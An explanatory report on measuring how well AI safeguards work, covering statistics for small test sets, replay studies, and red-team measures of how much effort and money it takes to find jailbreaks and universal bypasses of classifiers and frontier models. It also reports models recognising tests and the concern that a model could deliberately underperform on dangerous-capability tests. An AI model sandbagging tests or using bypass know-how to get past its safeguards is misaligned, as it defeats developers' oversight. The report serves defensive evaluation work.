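Suppose the wholesaler puts 30 harmful test actions to its AI judge, and the judge blocks all of them. The observed miss rate is zero, but a judge that misses 5% of harmful actions would also get through 30 tests without a miss about one time in five. To find out which miss rates the result rules out, let p be the true rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

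(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The upper limit is about 10% after 30 clean tests, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

A judge with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured would get through 30 tests without a miss only about once in 270 attempts, so a clean result is good evidence that the wholesaler's judge does better than that on cases of this kind. But the 95% describes how rarely a judge with a miss rate at the limit would produce a clean result, not the probability that the true rate lies below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

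A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two misses raise it to 6.3/n. One miss in 300 tests gives a limit of 1.6%. If the company then corrects the judge, it cannot drop the failed case and report 299 clean tests, because those tests were run on the old judge and the correction may have introduced a new fault.

### Error bars on small evaluations

The rule of three assumes that each test provides new information. Suppose an engineer writes 30 malicious emails and makes ten versions of each by changing names and dates. If the judge treats all versions of an email alike, the company effectively has 30 tests instead of 300, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 1%. If results for versions of the same email have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of judges gives about 55 independent tests and a limit of about 5.5%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024),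 Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended allowing for such groups of related questions, and found that doing so could more than triple the width of the error bars on popular AI tests.

The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable when there are few tests. It takes the rate p̂ observed in n tests and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For no misses in 30 tests, this gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the judge never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against this approach for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, because it understates the uncertainty.

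The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples, gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the miss rate, based on Anthropic's nine misses in 52 cases. For the wholesaler, with 100 harmful actions a month at $500 each, the expected monthly loss could be from about $4,500 to $15,000. The earlier estimate of $8,500 is still the best single guess, but a manager deciding whether to buy a second judge should know how wide the range is.

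### Replaying the same incidents

A company often needs far fewer cases to show that a safeguard helps than to show that the remaining failures are rare. Testers need thousands of cases, most of them uneventful, to establish a low failure rate. But they can compare two arrangements by choosing cases in which something went wrong and checking whether the outcome changes.

Suppose the wholesaler replays its 40 recorded incidents on a copy of its system, once without the judge and once with it. It needs both replays, because a language model may act differently each time, so some of the old errors would not recur anyway. The results might be:

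| | Harmful with the judge | Harmless with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without the judge | 12 | 8 |
| Harmless without the judge | 1 | 19 |

The outcome improved in eight cases and got worse in one, perhaps because the judge blocked the second half of a two-part correction and left an order in a muddle. The other 31 cases came out the same both ways and do not help to show which arrangement is better, so the sign test leaves them out. If the judge made no difference, each of the nine changes would be as likely to be for the worse as for the better, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least eight improvements would be:

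(9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 10/512 ≈ 0.02

Eight changes for the worse would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the figure to about 0.04. If the company had used a separate set of 40 incidents for each arrangement and found 20 harmful outcomes without the judge and 13 with it, an ordinary comparison of the two rates would have given about 0.11. Using the same incidents for both arrangements removes the possibility that one set was harder by chance.

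The 0.04 is the chance of a split this uneven if the judge made no difference. It is fair evidence that the judge does more good than harm on incidents like these. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, because by the Wilson formula the true share of changes that are improvements could be from 57% to 98%. The count also ignores severity, and the harm in the one case that got worse could exceed the harm prevented in the other eight. Because the company picked cases in which the agent had done harm, the replay does not measure how often the agent does harm in ordinary work, or how many harmless actions the judge would block.

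With fewer than six changed cases, the two-sided sign test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if every change is an improvement. The test is also invalid if the company tries several judges and reports only the best. If ten judges were all useless, and each had a 4% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is about one in three.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation, because the agent may take a step it did not take the first time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a workaround in which testers start a model from the same point in a recorded session, and a second language model simulates each tool's output using a snapshot of the project files and the recorded tool calls. But the simulation may contain inconsistencies, and the tested model may behave differently if it notices them.

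### Why tests cannot show extremely low failure rates

Some failures are so harmful that even one in 10,000 uses would be too many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a given critical system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support the claim that a system meets this requirement.

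In the same year, Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

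Programmers normally repair a program as they test it, but the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how fast one program would improve, using data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

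Butler and Finelli found one exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. The wholesaler's approval gate is closer to this case, since it may handle only a few deletions a day and engineers could test it thousands of times an hour. The AI judge is also fast, but a person has to decide whether each verdict was right, which may take several minutes.

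Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. They first suppose that the observer considers every rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also work backwards from a conclusion an observer might want to reach. Suppose that after 1,000 hours without a failure, someone gives the system an even chance of surviving another million. In their example, that person must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

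These results apply to extreme requirements. Most miss rates in the studies of AI judges and filters are between 1% and 20%, and a few hundred good tests are informative at those rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that engineers who only follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce the risk.

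A more recent method, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), tries to forecast failures that have not yet happened. It estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each test question, even if the model never gives one during the test. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular pattern as the number of questions grows, and the researchers used this pattern to predict behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Each test provides more information than a pass or failure alone, because the method also takes near failures into account. But the forecast is still an extrapolation, like the trend that Butler and Finelli examined, and it may fail if people later ask different kinds of questions.

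### Using earlier evidence without overstating it

If testing alone can't support a claim, the rest has to come from what people already know, such as how a similar safeguard performed. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the details of that prior can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that details nobody can justify lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning".

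Conservative Bayesian inference can be used when an assessor can't defend a full prior distribution but can defend one statement about it. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed, so beliefs that nobody has defended don't strengthen the conclusion.

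Suppose the wholesaler wants to be 95% confident that its judge misses less than 1% of a certain type of attack, and already has good reason to be 80% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. The most pessimistic prior places that 80% at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate the statement allows. It places the other 20% just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean test result is as likely as it can be. After n clean tests:

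confidence = 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

The result reaches 95% after 173 clean tests, compared with 299 when the company relies on testing alone. The same formula gives very different answers for other starting points:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Someone who starts out doubtful needs more tests than the rule of three requires, while someone who is already 95% confident needs none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar comparison for driverless cars and concludes that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high.

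Critics can therefore object that the method shifts the argument from what the tests show to whether the 80% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini had already doubted that experience with earlier software could justify a strong prior. Nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and people have often made strong claims for development methods on little evidence. Even if a method has produced ten good programs out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at about 92%, which is much too low for an airliner.

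Supporters reply that expert judgement enters the decision anyway. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) argue that experts' beliefs will continue to matter because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and that a formal method at least exposes those beliefs to criticism. Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers tests in which one failure makes the next more or less likely.

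A supplier's test on other companies' emails gives the wholesaler weak support for a figure of 80%. A year's record of the same judge on a similar inbox would be much better. The wholesaler can also repeat the calculation with priors of 50% and 90%. If it would make the same decision either way, the dispute over the prior doesn't matter much in its case.

### Evidence from a system in use

Engineers can get more evidence from the same test cases by removing one layer at a time from a copy of the system, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their guard model, and running the cases again. This shows what each layer adds to the others. The method can mislead if two layers do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing and both look useless. A company that then removed both would lose the protection altogether, so engineers also need to try removing pairs.

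They can also plant known faults, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts. Suppose the wholesaler protects the database and plants 20 fake harmful requests over a month, and the judge catches 18. The estimated miss rate is 10%, with a range of about 3% to 30%. If the judge also caught nine real harmful requests that month, the company can estimate that about ten occurred and one got through. Both estimates assume that the planted requests are as hard to catch as the real ones, which may not be true if the people who wrote them know what the judge looks for.

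In a record-only trial, the judge examines real actions and records its verdicts but blocks nothing, while the existing controls stay in place. The company learns how many harmless actions the judge would have blocked before any employee's work is disrupted. OpenAI points out that safeguards that block actions make it harder to learn how a model would have behaved without them, and a record-only trial avoids that problem.

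The judge's misses are much harder to find this way, because they are mixed in with thousands of harmless actions that the judge would rightly have allowed. With the earlier figures, the judge would allow about 9,877 of the 10,000 actions in a month, and 17 of those would be harmful. An employee who checked 300 of the allowed actions at random would have a 60% chance of finding no harmful ones. The company would learn more by checking every allowed deletion, where a miss would do the most harm. A record-only trial also doesn't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, such as whether it tries another route.

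Staged release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. The agent might begin by editing invoices for one branch, then for every branch, and only later be allowed to delete records. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. After n clean actions, and with no other information, the chance of at least one failure in the next m is m / (n + m), so after 9,000 clean actions the company could allow another 1,000 with a 10% risk of at least one failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more careful version called confidence bootstrapping. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. This limit rises as safe operation continues, and each stage of the release is tied to it.

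### Driverless cars: 275 million miles and 271 million miles

Driverless cars have a longer public record than almost any other autonomous system, and people often use the same record to support different claims. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the answer:

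3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. The distance is almost the same as RAND's, but Waymo's figure is for injuries and RAND's is for deaths.

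Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With this many crashes, chance could move the 82% reduction by only about three percentage points either way. There is less data on serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Chance is still very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

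Deaths are too rare to compare on their own. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three over this distance, and Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo's record also fails to meet RAND's condition of no deaths. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but RAND's condition excludes any death, regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed for the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. The fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but this infers one kind of harm from another, and a machine's rare errors may not resemble those of people.

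The injury comparison depends on the estimate for human drivers. People often don't report minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human figures by 32%. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in its own study of 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. For all crashes that people would normally report to the police, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the institute cautioned that the sample there was small.

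Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that Waymo's advantage may come mostly from automatic emergency braking. If so, the figures still show that replacing average human driving with Waymo's cars reduces injuries, but not that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive person driving a new car with automatic emergency braking.

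Clubic also notes that the analysis covers only city streets. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the state's regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The regulator could reach that conclusion without disputing Waymo's figures for city streets.

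The freeway decision also shows the value of recording near misses. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. This is weak evidence that the next incident will be harmless, since the 95% upper limit on the chance of injury in each is still about 24%. But 11 incidents were enough to reveal a recurring fault before anyone was hurt, which injury statistics alone could not have done.

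### Cases, versions and models that recognise a test

More tests do not help if they test the wrong thing. The wholesaler's 40 incidents are the ones someone noticed, so they probably include few quiet errors, such as a wrong price that a customer paid without complaint. They also date from when the agent had less power. If engineers wrote the judge's instructions after reading those same incidents, a good result on the replay may show only that the judge can handle cases its designers had already seen. The company should set some incidents aside before work on the safeguard starts, and add new ones as the agent's duties change. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the settings that produced them.

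The safeguard may also change without notice, as one of the judges did in Yang's study. The old results then describe a version no longer in use. A new version is usually better, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The wholesaler can record the model version with every result and rerun a fixed set of cases at regular intervals. Because the cases are the same each time, the sign test can show whether a new version is worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes recent methods for applying evidence from an old version to a new one, if there is good reason to believe the change was an improvement.

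Unlike aircraft software, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the fear that a model will behave well only while people are testing it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned that they might be in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases,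 but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

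These scores would have been poor estimates of how often the models ignore warnings in real use, but they were useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in practice. This gives companies another reason to trust comparisons more than absolute rates, although a comparison could mislead if only one of the models recognised the test.

The error could also be in the more dangerous direction. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on records of real work at the company, but does not plan to rely on realism alone. A record-only trial is less prone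 to this problem because the agent is doing its ordinary work, with no invented emails or simulated tools to reveal that it is being tested.

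## How should a safeguard be tested against people who adapt to it?

A fixed set of test cases is a better guide to accidents than to an adaptive attacker, who studies the safeguard and keeps trying until something works. Suppose a tester sends the wholesaler's AI judge 1,000 differently worded malicious emails and the judge blocks 999, for an average miss rate of 0.1%. An attacker who finds the one email that works can keep resending it, and if the judge treats it the same way each time, the miss rate on those repeats is 100%.

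If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, the two quantities are:

fixed-test average = (s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

adaptive attacker's success = the largest s(a) among all the attacks the attacker can find

The second quantity includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so testing against a list of known attacks cannot measure it. Testers have to search for the worst case, and the result depends on how well they search.

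OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The scores are good evidence that Astra resists these particular attacks better, but they do not measure how long someone would need to find a new jailbreak or how much harm it would allow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences with strong results on fixed tests repeatedly failed when researchers adapted their attacks to them.

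### Measuring the attacker's effort

Suppose the wholesaler hires a red team, which is a group of testers who play the attacker, and asks it to make the agent delete a customer record without permission. The red team could replace the single success rate with six measures:

- **Expert hours:** the working time until the first bypass.
- **Money:** the cost of finding it, including wages, computing and access to the model.
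- **Success within a fixed budget:** how often testers succeed with, say, 40 hours or $5,000.
- **Breadth:** whether the same bypass also works on other records, files and payments.
- **Usefulness:** how much harm the attacker can do with the result that they could not have done otherwise.
- **Time to detect and repair:** how long the bypass keeps working after someone first uses it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports the model's worst-case performance at different fixed attacker budgets, using attacks that adapt over the course of a conversation. OpenAI expects results to vary more at high budgets, because doing well there requires the model to withstand every scenario and the grading program to make no mistakes. The test leaves out the filters that protect the model in actual use.

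Universal bypasses, which work on most or all harmful requests in a subject, are the most worrying kind because someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to many questions. Testers set different thresholds for calling a bypass universal. Anthropic's challenges required answers to every question on a list, while the nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of requests in one area of risk.

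A bypass may also make the model less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one bypass technique and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who defeated the safeguards in this way would get worse advice than an unguarded model could give. This loss of competence is a weak basis for future safety, because more recent research cited by FAR.AI found that it disappears as models become more capable.

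Two proposals from 2026 combine several of these measures into a severity rating for bypasses in cybersecurity. In July, Anthropic published a draft that scores how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The overall rating is zero if the attacker gains nothing. The draft doesn't score repair time separately, but assessors may raise the rating if no quick repair is possible. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a similar scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

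### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its own experts need to find a universal bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert found one for the first system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new technique.

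One search per system is a small sample, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break and a tester was as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other. Then:

chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first = 1 / (1 + r)

With r at 42, that chance is about 2%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% range for the true ratio, on the same assumptions, from just above 1 to more than 1,000. The need for a new technique is separate evidence that the second system was harder to break.

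The improvement did not extend to every system or subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of UK AISI's red team says that getting a model to answer requests outside the best-protected subjects may take only about ten minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. It found universal bypasses in every system it had tested.

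Results from 2026 do not show a further rise in bypass time from hours to days. The Decoder reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the shorter time does not mean that safeguards had weakened. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute found universal cyber bypasses for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The bypasses also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

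### Anthropic's public challenges

Anthropic has run a longer series of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to check what users ask and what the model answers. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and has a language model generate examples of each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a two-month bug bounty in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting a single bypass that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

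The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Even when the researchers combined each person's reports, nobody had answered more than six questions in full detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it as a product.

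Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version covering chemical weapons. Compared with the unguarded model, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computation. On a fixed set of artificial attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single technique in that set unlocked all ten test questions, which the researchers took as a sign that it also protected against universal bypasses.

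In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by the new classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people who passed at least the first level spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. One of the four used a universal bypass, which was the kind missing from the fixed test.

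The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. The challenge was harder in that participants had only seven days, a limit real attackers do not face.

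Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs, again using paid testers and eight target questions. In the table, a serious bypass is one that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal bypass is one that got answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Universal bypasses | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
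|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production version first checks the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced it. Only about 5.5% of traffic then goes to a separate filter. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this version, and the one serious bypass took 30 hours to find.

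The evidence for the savings is strong. The production version's refusal rate comes from a month-long record-only trial on real traffic. The evidence for greater resistance is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, so testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time in a system no more resistant than the first. They would find no universal bypass about a third of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although one tester may make thousands of closely related ones.

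The count of zero universal bypasses for the third design also depends on who tested it. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### The price of a bypass

Human and automated searches for a bypass are easier to compare when their costs are expressed in money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the price of a universal bypass for four leading models in July 2026. Their toolkit at FAR.AI randomly combined known techniques into 1,000 attacks and ran them against each model, dropping failures early to save money. The tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

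The toolkit found 63 universal bypasses for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced red-teamer then chose 500 combinations by hand, which produced 385 universal bypasses for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but still none for the other two.

For Fable and Sol, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000. This is a statistical lower limit, based on reasoning similar to the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, up to about 0.3% of the random combinations might still work, so an attacker who keeps trying them at random should expect to need at least 333 more. The limit does not apply to an attacker who searches more intelligently. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adjust each attempt to the model's previous response, which an adaptive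 attacker would use.

A low price for breaking a model is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than a high price is of security. If a random search can break a model for $58, a skilled attacker probably can too, but a model that survives the random search may still fall to a skilled attacker. The true number of bypasses may also be higher than the automatic grader reported. When people checked a sample of 600 attempts, they found that the grader had missed about 24% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

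*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so the security of all the available models depends heavily on the weakest. Because of this substitution, a $58 bypass for one model reduces the value of a $14,000 defence on another, provided the first model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

### What a failed search proves

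The rule of three also applies to hours of searching. If testers find no universal bypass in 3,000 hours, similar testers might still find one every 1,000 hours. The result of Anthropic's first challenge was therefore compatible with that of its second, in which participants found one in 3,700 hours. A company can't use either figure to predict what a different group of people would achieve.

The skill of the testers matters more than their number, as the outside experts showed when they broke Anthropic's third design. Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours excludes people who failed the first level. Including them brings the total to more than 10,000 hours from 13,960 users, but most of the extra time probably came from beginners.

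Access can save testers a lot of work. OpenAI gave the Institute's team prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some layers so that the team could attack others separately. If the team couldn't find a bypass with all this help, that would be much better evidence that the safeguards are strong than if someone with an ordinary account couldn't find one. But if the team does find a bypass, an outsider would need more time than the team did to find it.

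A short deadline can make a system look unbreakable. If Anthropic had ended its public challenge after five days, it could have truthfully reported that nobody had passed all eight levels. The reward rules can also limit what a test finds. In the first challenge, participants earned their reward once an answer contained half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful bypass. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filters.

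A report on the wholesaler's judge should include all of this. For example, it could state that two experienced testers had the judge's full instructions, searched for 40 hours each with a $5,000 bonus on offer, and could not get a record deleted. A manager would learn much more from that than from "The judge withstood expert testing." The test should also cover the whole system as installed. One apparent universal bypass in Anthropic's first challenge came from a programming error that let the model continue briefly after the filter had flagged its answer.

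Bug bounties can continue the search for flaws after release, if researchers think reporting their findings is worthwhile. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not promise to act. A lack of reports may therefore mean that nobody has found a flaw, or that those who found one did not report it.

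### When a result should expire

"Seven expert hours" is a useful measure only while attackers have to do the work themselves. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how a chatbot refused questions from four experts at the Institute, who then used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an attacker may need money for computing more than expertise or time.

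Developers can use the same kind of tools. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal bypasses before it released GPT-5.6. It planned to continue the automated search after launch and to retest the model whenever it fixed a reported bypass. But better attack tools can make an old test result obsolete even if the safeguard hasn't changed. If the cost of a search halved every six months, a bypass that costs $14,000 to find today would cost $3,500 in a year.

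A test result should expire when the model, the filters or their settings change, when the system gains new capabilities, when a relevant attack method becomes public, or when attackers get much better tools. A new version may be better in one area and worse in another. In the FAR.AI tests with hand-picked attacks, the number of universal bypasses for biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other areas.

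Repairs also make test results out of date. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore describes the safeguards before those updates.

A bypass can become less useful over time. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Such a bypass would have been severe before anyone knew of the flaw, but its rating would be zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Rerunning old bypasses tests only whether old repairs still work, so the wholesaler also needs to search regularly for new bypasses with current tools, perhaps every few months.

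### Obscurity, delay and repair

A weakness of effort-based measures is that a company can improve its score by hiding how its safeguard works. Testers would then spend their first ten hours discovering what the wholesaler's judge checks, and those hours would count as security. A leak or a former employee could reveal this information and remove that protection overnight. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

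Testers can largely avoid this problem by starting with what a well-informed attacker would know. Anthropic described its system's design to the participants in its first challenge, and OpenAI gave the Institute much more information. The hours then measure how hard the safeguard is to defeat, because testers spend less time finding out what it is. A company can still keep some details secret, as Anthropic does, as long as it doesn't count the secrecy as part of the result.

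Delay also has a value of its own if the company uses it to detect and repair bypasses. Suppose one attacker works continuously, needs A hours to find a bypass, and can use it for R hours before the company notices and repairs it. The attacker then starts again. In the long run:

share of time with a working bypass = R / (A + R)

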